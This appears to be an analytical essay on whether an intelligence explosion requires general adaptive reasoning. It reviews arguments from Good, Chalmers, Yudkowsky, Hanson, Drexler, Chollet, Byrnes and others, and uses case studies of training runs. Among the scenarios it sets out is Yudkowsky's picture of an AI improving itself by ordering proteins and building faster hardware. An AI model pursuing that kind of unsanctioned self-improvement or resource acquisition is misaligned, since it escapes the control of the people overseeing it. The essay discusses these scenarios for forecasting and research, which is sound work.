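# Does an intelligence explosion require general adaptive reasoning?

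## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, those systems help even more with the next ones, and progress keeps accelerating. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. It has become a practical concern because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

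People who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously disagree about what kind of AI it would require. Some think the systems would have to approach unfamiliar problems as good scientists do, by forming a theory, testing it, and giving it up when the evidence goes against it. Others think extreme skill at a handful of research tasks would be enough. Much of this dispute is about which parts of AI research a machine can do, so it helps to know what that research involves.

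### How a frontier model is developed

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Most of today's are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. Each is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), have it predict each next token, and adjust the parameters after every batch to reduce the prediction error, or *loss*. Further training turns this predictor into a system that follows instructions and works through problems.

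Training is only one stage of the research. Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at mathematics. It first has to choose which possible cause of the weakness to investigate. The cause could be the training text, the design of the network or the later training. The team can't investigate everything, so it guesses that the text contains too few worked proofs. Next it designs an experiment. A full-size training run can take three months or more, so the team plans two small models that differ only in their share of proofs. Engineers write and debug the code that collects the proofs and feeds them in. They train both models across many machines and watch for hardware faults. Finally, they test both models on problems that were not in the training text.

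Suppose the model with more proofs does slightly better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else. The team has to judge whether the gain is real or noise, and whether it would hold at a thousand times the size. The team uses its answers to decide what to try next, and the cycle starts again.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide the work in much the same way, into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Their division roughly follows that of Owen (2024), who interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days for *Automation of AI R&D*. Coding and debugging often took a lot of their time, while high-level planning took relatively little but was crucial to a project's success. One participant warned that automating half of a researcher's hours might speed up the research by much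 more or much less than that figure suggests.

AI can also take over some stages well before others. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked on each part of the project, from 1 to 5. Running and monitoring experiments got a 4, meaning the AI worked on its own towards objectives that people had set. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm got a 2, meaning people specified the procedure and dealt with the exceptions. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own practice, but they are enough to show that "AI does AI research" can be true of one stage and false of another. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people in the industry at large still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

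### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to develop better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next generation. Despite the word "self", no system has to rewrite itself. A model that writes the training code for a separate successor counts, and so does one that generates the successor's training data, even if people do most of the remaining work.

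Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term this broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it much more narrowly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses an older sense, in which a system adjusts its own functioning and so gets better at making further adjustments. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about current AI and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It has begun in the broad sense but, as Anthropic itself says, not in Anthropic's sense.

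An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating through its own feedback. The feedback can also be weaker. Ord allows for gains that only multiply the speed of progress, and for gains that quickly fizzle out. To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose each generation of models improves on the last by the same amount, and the first takes twelve months to develop.

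- If the following generations take six months, then three, then six weeks, progress is accelerating through its own feedback. This is an intelligence explosion for as long as the pattern holds.
- If they take eight months, then seven, then six and a half, and the figure settles at six, AI has doubled the pace of research and the pace stays there.
- If they take ten months, then twelve, then fifteen, improvements are getting harder to find faster than AI is getting better at finding them.

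All three cases involve recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues instead define an intelligence explosion by its result, a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The two definitions will usually cover the same events. They differ if AI research jumps once to a far higher speed and then stays there, which would meet the definition by result without any continuing acceleration.

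### Three things called "general"

People call an AI system general for at least three different reasons.

Breadth of knowledge isn't enough to do research. A language model can answer questions on contract law, organic chemistry and medieval history, and no single person knows as much, but a good library also has broad knowledge and can't do research.

Another is the range of tasks one system does well, such as translating, writing software, summarising reports and solving geometry problems. This is closer to what research needs. But the system may have this range because it was trained on each kind of task separately, in which case the range is weak evidence about how it would handle a task unlike any of them.

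*General adaptive reasoning* is the ability to form a theory of an unfamiliar problem, test it, and revise or drop it when evidence on many interacting variables goes against it. Knowledge helps but isn't enough, because someone can know a field thoroughly and still cling to a wrong theory in it for years. The ability comes in degrees, and a system's reasoning can be general if it revises its theories across many fields, even if it does so less well than a competent scientist in each.

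*Narrow superhuman performance*, by contrast, means better results than the best humans achieve on a limited class of tasks, usually tasks with a clear measure of success. Chess programs are a familiar example. Within AI research, the natural candidates are *well-specified tasks*, where someone fixes the goal and the test of success before the work starts. For example, Anthropic gives each of its new models code that trains a small AI system, and the model has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Recent models are far better at this than skilled researchers. "Work out why our models are bad at long proofs, and whether we should care" is not a well-specified task, because part of the job is to decide what would count as an answer.

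A good result on a well-specified task doesn't show how the system achieved it. A system that made code faster, for example, may have understood why the code was slow, or it may have tried thousands of variations and kept whatever worked. The difference may not matter for that task, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the system will do when there are too many variations to try or when nobody has supplied a test.

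### Revising a theory in practice

Training runs that go wrong for unknown reasons show what this ability involves, but public accounts of them are fairly rare. Hugging Face complains in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) that research reports tend to show only what worked.

Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, published an account of one such run from 2025. The model had 32 billion parameters. The team had already trained one with 8 billion, and for the larger model it reused much the same training text and a learning schedule that had worked well for the smaller one. Most of this also worked at the larger size, but the loss kept spiking, jumping up and then falling back.

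The team's first theory was that the spikes were harmless as long as the model recovered quickly and its longer-term course didn't change. The model did recover quickly, which supported the theory. When the team made the curve public, some outsiders told the team that the run was already doomed, while others whom it trusted said privately that things were probably fine. Then, between about 70,000 and 80,000 training steps, the run became unstable, and the theory was no longer tenable.

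What was causing the spikes? *qk norm*, a blog note that summarises a thread by Marin's David Hall, lists some of the remedies that the team tried. Each one doubles as a test of a theory, whether or not the team thought of it in that way:

- If particular batches of text were to blame, skipping the steps where the spikes occurred should have ended them.
- If the trouble was an occasional oversized change to the parameters, capping the size of the changes should have worked.
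- If the fault lay in the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, then replacing it should have helped.

None of these solved the problem, which made it more likely that the fault was in the network itself rather than in the data or the updates.

Marin's retrospective reports that the training instability finally went away when the team switched, mid-run, to an architecture that includes QK-Norm. Language models contain attention layers, which compare lists of numbers called queries with others called keys to determine how much each token should draw on the rest. The comparison multiplies queries by keys, so if both grow tenfold, the scores grow a hundredfold, and a few huge scores can destabilise training. QK-Norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the comparison. Its success supports the theory that the attention scores caused the instability, though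 less strongly than a direct measurement of the cause would.

Late in the run, the team also discovered that problems from a standard mathematics test had leaked into the training text and that the procedure for shuffling the text was faulty. The leak is worse for anyone revising a theory, because it corrupts the evidence. A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without being any better at mathematics.

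Some mysterious failures can be diagnosed with less revision than this. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time and isolated a single debugging flag as the cause. This method works when there is only one cause. If there had been two faults, each sufficient to crash the jobs, fixing either one alone would have changed nothing, and the method would have wrongly ruled out both. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because even twenty on-off settings allow more than a million combinations. An investigator then needs some theory of how the parts interact to decide which combinations to test.

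### Starting, sustaining, spreading

Whether an intelligence explosion requires general adaptive reasoning is really three questions, since there are three things that the reasoning might be required for.

1. *Starting.* Does AI speed up AI research?
2. *Sustaining.* Does the speed-up continue without human researchers?
3. *Spreading.* Do the gains reach other fields?

One can consistently hold that AI without general adaptive reasoning could start the feedback loop but not sustain it. If Marin's team had an assistant that could write and run each attempted fix in minutes, but would never have thought of changing the architecture, it would save them weeks of work. Without the people, though, it would keep producing new ways of capping the updates while the run failed. AI can start the loop by doing only part of the work faster, but to sustain it without people, AI has to cope with whatever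 comes up at every stage. It is still unclear how often that requires a revised theory and how often a very fast search is enough.

A person can also believe that AI systems could not sustain an intelligence explosion without doubting the systems' ability to reason. The systems might be excellent scientists but still have to wait months for training runs to finish, or run short of computing power for their experiments.

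Sustaining and spreading can also occur separately. AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, so an AI system can change something, see quickly whether it helped, and try again. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that advances in biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world. AI research could then run without people and keep accelerating while drug development hardly sped up. Anthropic, on the other hand, expects systems capable of automated AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science. Spreading could also occur without sustaining. Human researchers with AI assistants might build models that prove useful in every hospital and law firm, but people would still be indispensable to building them.

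The answers affect forecasts of when an intelligence explosion might happen. Someone who thinks narrow skill is enough can extrapolate from how fast AI is improving at coding and running experiments, but someone who thinks general adaptive reasoning is necessary must also estimate when AI will have it. The answers also affect forecasts of what happens afterwards, because an acceleration confined to AI research would reach medicine or manufacturing much later than one that spreads to other fields.

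## How much generality the original arguments assume

The case for an intelligence explosion began as a short argument about a machine that is better than people at everything. In some later versions the machine needs only one narrow ability, and in others many systems share the work and none of them is general.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that people would build one within the twentieth century. His argument runs:

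1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine could design a better one still.
4. Repeating this produces an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

It isn't obvious that a machine better than people at design could design a machine better than itself. Chalmers (2010) explains why it could in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument. People build the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can be no better than the best machine people could design. Because it is better than people at design, it can design something better than that best machine, and therefore better than itself.

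Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument depends on only one of them, machine design. A machine that was better than anyone at designing machines but hopeless at poetry, law and medicine could still design a better designer, which could in turn design a better one.

Good's full definition does save him from having to list the skills that machine design requires, though. Unlike chess, machine design draws on many different skills. When Marin's training run kept going wrong, getting to a better model required writing code, reading loss curves and giving up the theory that the loss spikes were harmless. Good's machine has every intellectual skill, so it has whichever ones design requires. Anyone who starts from a narrower machine has to say which skills it needs.

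Good's conclusion is also broader than his premise about design. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make. But if the machine could only design other machines, people would still have to invent vaccines, unless it could design a machine to invent them.

Good was unsure how much of intelligence is routine. He noted that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, which is close to general adaptive reasoning. He connected this ability with the hard statistical problem of estimating the probability of events that have never occurred. But he also thought that much of what looks like imagination in chess is routine for a master. He suggested shuffling the starting pieces, which gives 1,440 essentially different positions, so that a program couldn't rely on memorised openings to beat a grandmaster. A program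 that played well from all of them would have shown that it could handle unfamiliar positions, though only in chess.

### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

Chalmers first restates Good's argument using a single measure of intelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

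Chalmers's move from AI+ to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by pointing out that fairly small differences in ability between people can make an enormous difference to what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers admits that the thesis could fail. If a 10 per cent gain in intelligence led to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor the hypothesis's other leading defenders have given enough support for such growth assumptions.

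In this version, a single number represents every ability, so a system that becomes more intelligent is supposed to improve at design and everything else at once. Many people doubt that such a number exists, especially for machines. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that doesn't mention intelligence.

Take any cognitive capacity that one can compare between systems, such as programming ability, and call its measure G. Now let G′ be the highest G that a system is able to create in another system. If a programmer who scores 100 is able to write a program that scores 110, the programmer's G is 100 and their G′ is 110. G is *self-amplifying*, relative to some starting system, under two conditions:

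- The starting system can create something with more G than it has itself.
- Among the systems that descend from it, more G brings at least proportionately more G′. In symbols, whenever G(a) > G(b), G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. G is self-amplifying, relative to us.
2. G loosely tracks some cognitive capacity H in the systems downstream from us.
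3. So, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far above human levels.

"Loosely tracks" means that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. "Defeaters" are whatever stops systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system.

G can be narrow. A system could satisfy the first premise without being able to discuss chemistry or plan a holiday. The only assumption of generality is the correlation, in the second premise, between G and the other things we care about.

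To illustrate the correlation, suppose people score 100 on both programming (G) and scientific reasoning (H), and can build a system that scores 110 on programming. That system has 10 per cent more G than people do, so its G′ must be at least 10 per cent above their G′ of 110, or at least 121. The next system therefore scores at least 121 on programming, and so on.

| Generation | G | H if it loosely tracks G | H if the tracking fails |
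|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 107 | 105 |
| 2 | 121 | 114 | 108 |
| 3 | 133 | 121 | 109 |
| 4 | 146 | 129 | 109 |

Where H tracks G, I have no need for them to rise equally fast.

 

In the column where tracking holds, a thousandfold rise in G brings a hundredfold rise in H, proportions that Chalmers uses as an example. If G grows 10 per cent a generation, it reaches a hundred times the human level after 49 generations, and H does so after 73. In the column where tracking fails, each gain in H is half the one before, so H never passes 110 however high G goes. The two values of H differ by only two points after one generation, so early results would be a poor guide to whether the correlation holds.

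If programming ability (G) does not correlate with other abilities, such as scientific ability (H), the explosion is in programming alone, and the systems write better and better programs while remaining only slightly better than people at science. Chalmers replies that G need only track the ability to *create* systems with H. An AI programmer that knew no biology might still build an AI biologist. This reply works best where the programmer can tell whether it has succeeded. It can test a chess program by playing against it, but it would need laboratory experiments to find out whether its biologist's theories were right.

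A bigger difficulty is that programming ability alone might not satisfy the first premise. Suppose each system programs 10 per cent better than the last, but progress depends on knowing when to drop a mistaken theory about why training runs fail. Programming would improve, but G′ would stall. Chalmers allows for a case like this, in which G and H are only jointly self-amplifying and it takes high values of both to produce higher values of each. A system would then need theory revision from the start, because it would be part of what drives the loop. People who think narrow skill is enough have to hold that something like programming is self-amplifying without theory revision.

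Chalmers doesn't require even the first system to be general. He says that a system far below human level overall could in principle start an intelligence explosion if it could design a better successor. But he adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this ability, and that an explosion among deliberately limited systems would be limited too.

### One general ability or many tools

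*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, where optimization means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a game towards a win but could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, whereas a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across domains, but it is much slower and more wasteful than an engineer, so the definition includes efficiency.

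His argument for an explosion is roughly this:

1. An AI could use its intelligence to improve its own algorithms, obtain more computing power and run faster.
2. People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in their own brains like this, so human progress is a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve.
3. Human ancestors became much more intelligent without exponentially more natural selection, so improvements in intelligence probably don't become hard to find very quickly.
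4. An AI's abilities could therefore grow much faster than human abilities have.

The original arguments assume generality when they use human evolution as evidence. Human ancestors evolved an ability that people now use for everything from hunting to physics. The improvement of that ability is weak evidence that a program for speeding up code would keep improving too. Yudkowsky himself observes that nobody gets an explosion by repeatedly running an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on itself. The first pass may produce a faster compiler, but it applies the same optimizations as before, so another pass improves little.

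His scenario needs generality again once the easy software improvements run out. He supposes that by then the AI is intelligent enough to predict protein structures. It orders custom proteins from laboratories, uses them to build molecular machinery, and ends up with much faster processors. Each step is in a different field. Protein structure prediction turned out to be a weak sign of general ability, however. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system built for that task, predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments, but it couldn't design processors.

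Still, Yudkowsky thinks an explosion could start with far less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. As an upper bound on the ability needed, he imagines an AI as capable as John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, exploring computer science faster and in more directions than any earlier designer. He argues that if such an AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guesses that the real threshold is well below this but far above an improved compiler. The system might be very good at computer science and still bad at persuading people.

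Yudkowsky expects a lower threshold partly because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding. That took perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ attempts, counting each organism as one, by an estimate he cites. An AI might search more cleverly than evolution but less cleverly than a computer scientist, and compensate by trying many more designs than the scientist could. It is unclear whether it could try enough of them, and Yudkowsky allows that it might make no progress until it could do computer science about as well as people.

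In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that there was one central thing for them to improve. He thought that minds are capable mostly because they contain a great many separate tools and pieces of knowledge. His reply comes to this:

1. Ability across many tasks comes from an accumulation of many tools.
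2. Improving one tool mostly helps with the tasks that use it.
3. Developers can copy, buy and trade tools.
4. So progress comes from the whole economy, and no single system gets far ahead by improving itself.

In a research proposal, Hanson contrasts AI built through a fairly steady accumulation of software tools with AI that comes from a dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. He also allows for fast growth, and Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the world economy could come to double every month to a year. In Hanson's version, the generality belongs to an economy full of specialists, so no single machine has to have it.

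Much then depends on whether improvements to one system can be transferred to others. Yudkowsky points out that human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't acquire their genes, while poorer countries can catch up with richer ones by importing their knowledge. He expected AI systems to be too different to share much, but the rapid progress of chess programs after developers began to publish their code moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

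Language models have since given some support to Yudkowsky's view of generality, because one training method produces a model that can translate, write software and solve geometry problems. Hanson's view of how improvement happens has held up better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match a leading image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year. It attributes such gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Still, a small change to a general model can improve it at many tasks at once, which we wouldn't expect with a collection of separate tools. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further than Hanson and denies that any intelligence is general in the sense Yudkowsky's argument needs.

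### Research without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to AI research itself in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured a growing collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task and delivers a result. None of them needs long-term goals or a plan to improve itself. His argument, in outline:

1. AI research and development consists of tasks.
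2. Developers can automate these tasks one after another, with systems built for each.
3. Better services make it quicker to develop further services.
4. AI development can therefore feed on its own results without any general agent.

A team that wants its next model to be better at mathematics might use one service to search the training text for gaps, another to write the code to collect proofs, another to train small trial models and another to test them. People choose between the results. If the team then uses what it learns to improve the coding service, the next cycle takes less time. The feedback loop involves the whole collection of services, even though no service improves itself or has information about the project's purpose.

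In Chalmers's terms, G would belong to the collection of services and the people who run it. This avoids the assumption, natural when reading Good, that the improver and what it improves must be a single mind. It also makes the loop look fairly easy to start, since any service that shortens the cycle contributes.

A fixed set of services covers only the tasks someone has already identified, which for Marin's team didn't at first include changing the architecture. Drexler calls his services comprehensive partly because they include the service of developing new services. That service can require general reasoning, because deciding what to develop can require forming a theory of an unfamiliar problem and being willing to drop it.

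Either people make those decisions and are still part of the loop, or AI makes them and the collection has general adaptive reasoning, even if no component has it alone. A company, for example, can discover that its whole approach is wrong and change course even if no employee understands all of its work. Drexler gives good reason to think that the reasoning needn't belong to a single agent, but he doesn't show that the loop can work without it.

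AI companies have also taken a somewhat different route from the one he pictured. They now use broadly trained models for much of their research, often running many copies on separate tasks. This suggests that building a separate system for each task is not the easiest way to automate research, though it doesn't refute his argument, which is about what is possible.

### Starting from systems that are already general

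Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoid the question of how general the first system must be by starting from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). They ask how AGI might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also started from human-level AI.

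Recursive improvement is only one of four routes that Genewein and colleagues consider. The others are scaling up AGI, finding a new approach to AI, and combining many AI systems into a collective more capable than its members. These routes can operate together. All four start with generality, so we can't use any of them to determine whether an explosion could have started without it.

Their discussion of systems short of AGI is more relevant. They think recursive improvement would probably have its largest effects if AI could do all of AI research, but it can also take much more modest forms. One example, which they think is plausibly already happening, is AI systems selecting or writing better training data for their successors. This requires some skill at judging data, and it could speed up research while people still decided what to do with the resulting models.

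They also consider what would happen if frontier systems gained no new abilities. Better hardware and more efficient algorithms might still cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Developers could then afford larger training runs and many more AI systems working on research, which could help to produce new abilities.

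Cheaper work lets a system make many more attempts without making its reasoning more general. The extra attempts help when one of them is right and a reliable test can identify it.

### Self-reference as the threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a requirement that is neither breadth of ability nor skill at research. They argue that a system which is to keep improving itself without outside help may need a usable description of its own workings. Their argument draws on von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself:

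1. Von Neumann held that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more so.
2. He found that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself as well as the machinery that acts on it.
3. By analogy, sustained self-improvement may require a system to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving.
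4. Existing evidence doesn't show that language models can do this for themselves.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine uses one description twice. It first follows the description as instructions for building a new machine, then copies the description into the new machine without interpreting it. The description therefore doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. A short program can print its own source code in the same way.

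Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, extends this from copying to any computable operation on programs. For any such operation, some program behaves as though it had applied the operation to its own source code. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and can modify any part of itself, an ability they call introspection.

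The theorem proves that such programs exist, but not that language models are among them or that a system without introspection can't contribute to a better successor. Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a candidate necessary condition for complete autonomous self-improvement within their formal setting. They base their verdict about current models on architecture and behaviour rather than the theorem alone.

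How demanding the condition is depends on what counts as the system. A language model can't normally inspect its own parameters while it answers a question. But if the system is a company's entire automated development process, including the model, its training code and its data, then its description is already on the company's computers. An AI with permission could read and edit those files like any others. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense requires no more self-knowledge than this, and human researchers have improved AI for decades without a complete description of their own brains.

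A complete self-description would not amount to general adaptive reasoning either. A program that prints its own source code has a perfect description of itself but can do nothing else. Zhang and colleagues also show that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible change, whether it would make the system better. Even a system that could read all of its own code would sometimes have to try a change, observe the result, and work out why it had been wrong.

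## Why theory revision may be needed, and how well AI systems do it

When a training run goes wrong and several causes might be interacting, there can be far more explanations than anyone has time to test. People who think an intelligence explosion requires general adaptive reasoning often have this difficulty in mind. They think a researcher needs a theory to decide which experiments are worth running, and that current AI systems are bad at replacing a theory that has failed.

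### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Suppose a team is considering ten changes to a training run, such as a new optimiser, a different mix of text and a larger batch size. It can switch each change on or off, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Testing them all in full-size runs of three months each, one after another, would take 256 years. Testing them on small models that train in an hour would take six weeks, which is practical. With twenty changes, though, even the hour-long runs would take 120 years.

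Few teams would try every combination. A more natural plan is eleven runs, one with nothing changed and one for each of the ten changes on its own. This is enough if the effects add up, so that a change that helps by 2 per cent alone helps by the same amount alongside the others. If pairs of changes can interact, there are also 45 pairs, and the team needs at least 56 runs to separate all the effects, even with perfect measurements. If any group of changes can interact, it needs all 1,024 runs.

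So the team has to assume something about how the changes work before it can choose its experiments. That assumption is a crude theory, and if it's wrong, the team won't be able to tell from the eleven runs.

Explaining a result can be harder still, because the researcher has to know which variables affect which others. One way to write down such an explanation is a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The diagram is acyclic if nobody can follow the arrows back to where they started. Three variables form three pairs, and each pair has three options: no arrow, or an arrow in either direction. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. Two of them go round in a circle, which leaves 25. The number then grows very fast:

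| Variables | Possible acyclic causal diagrams |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion diagrams a second would need about 130 years to get through the ones for ten variables.

A good experiment can rule out a huge number of diagrams at once, however, so nobody has to check them one by one. If every experiment eliminated half of the remaining diagrams, 62 experiments would be enough to single out one of the 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The hard part is finding experiments that informative, because a researcher has to know which explanations are still plausible and where their predictions differ. Otherwise, the researcher could easily spend months on experiments that would have come out the same way whichever explanation was true.

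The counts also apply only if the diagram includes the right variables. The remedy for Marin's unstable training run was a change to the network itself, so the team could have tested every combination of text batches, update sizes and optimisers without finding it.

### Interactions in AI training

AI training has many interactions like these. The best learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, depends on the optimiser and the batch size. A team that compares two optimisers at a learning rate that suits only one of them may reject the better one. A small collection of excellent text might be the best choice for a short run but a poor one for a long run, in which the model would train on the same pages dozens of times.

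A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, because scale interacts with every other factor. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model showed no sign of the instability that appeared at 32 billion. Cheap experiments on small models can't fully solve this problem, because a fault may appear only in larger ones.

This problem is less severe in much of AI research. Many improvements are nearly independent of one another, and correctness checks can test a program that makes training code faster. The combinatorial argument therefore applies mainly to sustaining the feedback loop without people, not to starting it.

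### Chollet on efficiency and bottlenecks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than how well it performs any particular task. If one program learns to play a new game well after a hundred rounds and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure, even if they end up equally good. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses the same idea to define artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

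By Chollet's definition, a system that needs a vast number of experiments is not very intelligent. But it might still improve AI if it has the resources to run them. The definition is a good test of whether a system learns as people do, which is a separate question from whether it can do the research.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper argues that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field, provided that the underlying model already knows enough about the field and something can check the answers exactly. It claims that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in the same way. According to the paper, machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still well out of reach in the spring of 2026.

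AI research partly meets both conditions. Models have been trained on many papers and programs about machine learning, and the loss gives quick feedback on a training run. But there is no quick way to check whether an improvement will still help at a thousand times the size. If the argument is right, AI might start the loop but is less likely to sustain it without people, and the gains are less likely to spread to fields where checking an answer takes years.

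Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, makes a different case. Yudkowsky quotes much of it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet's main arguments were:

1. No method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
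2. Most human problem-solving ability is in our tools and culture, and no individual could build an intelligence greater than their own.
3. When one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks.
4. Science is itself a self-improving system, and its progress has been roughly linear.

Yudkowsky's answer to the first argument is convincing. "All possible problems" includes problems in worlds where the past doesn't help predict the future, and nobody needs to solve those. Our world has regularities, and some methods of finding them work across a far wider range of problems than others. People worked out how to walk on the Moon, for example, although their ancestors never had to.

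The bottleneck argument is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold while they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times faster, which would still transform the field. He also agrees that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear, but he blames human institutions and doesn't expect a single AI system to have the same trouble. In a later podcast clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that the next bottleneck typically keeps it from becoming explosive.

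All of this bears on sustaining an explosion, but not on whether AI can reason like a scientist.

### Byrnes on a missing core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A single human brain design, without modification, invented farming, science and computers, though evolution can't have prepared it for them specifically.
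2. So some fairly simple method of learning allows a system to figure out unfamiliar things for itself.
3. Language models don't have it. They get almost all of their ability from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but makes it unclear how they could go much further.
4. Developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

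A person who wants to take up industrial design can simply learn it, without anyone first building a training course for a new kind of brain. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to do the same, and to keep learning while in use. As further evidence, he mentions children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created a sign language that had grammar. He says a language model trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the children had each other to talk to and a reason to communicate, which the model would lack.

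Byrnes predicts that language models will never get there, but says he isn't arguing for that prediction. Some evidence since then counts against the idea that models can't go beyond human knowledge. Developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that pass a check, which can reinforce methods that no person has written down. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Such solutions are new knowledge, though in a field where others can check a proof.

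Byrnes thinks language models will help researchers only in the way that search engines and programming libraries already do, and he doesn't expect them to sustain an explosion. He expects very abrupt progress once people find the missing method. He guesses that getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most two years, and that training might need only a single gaming graphics card. He presents these as guesses based on his views about the brain. He also points out that two neural network designs in a 2020 scaling study improved along different curves as they grew, so a new design needn't follow the same curve as today's.

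Byrnes doesn't think this would require recursive self-improvement. He criticises Yudkowsky for putting so much weight on AI's skill at AI research. He thinks an AI that good at research would owe its skill to a competence that extends to every other field, so getting from research to other fields wouldn't be a separate problem. He agrees with Chollet that current systems are missing something, but disagrees with him about nearly all the consequences of adding it.

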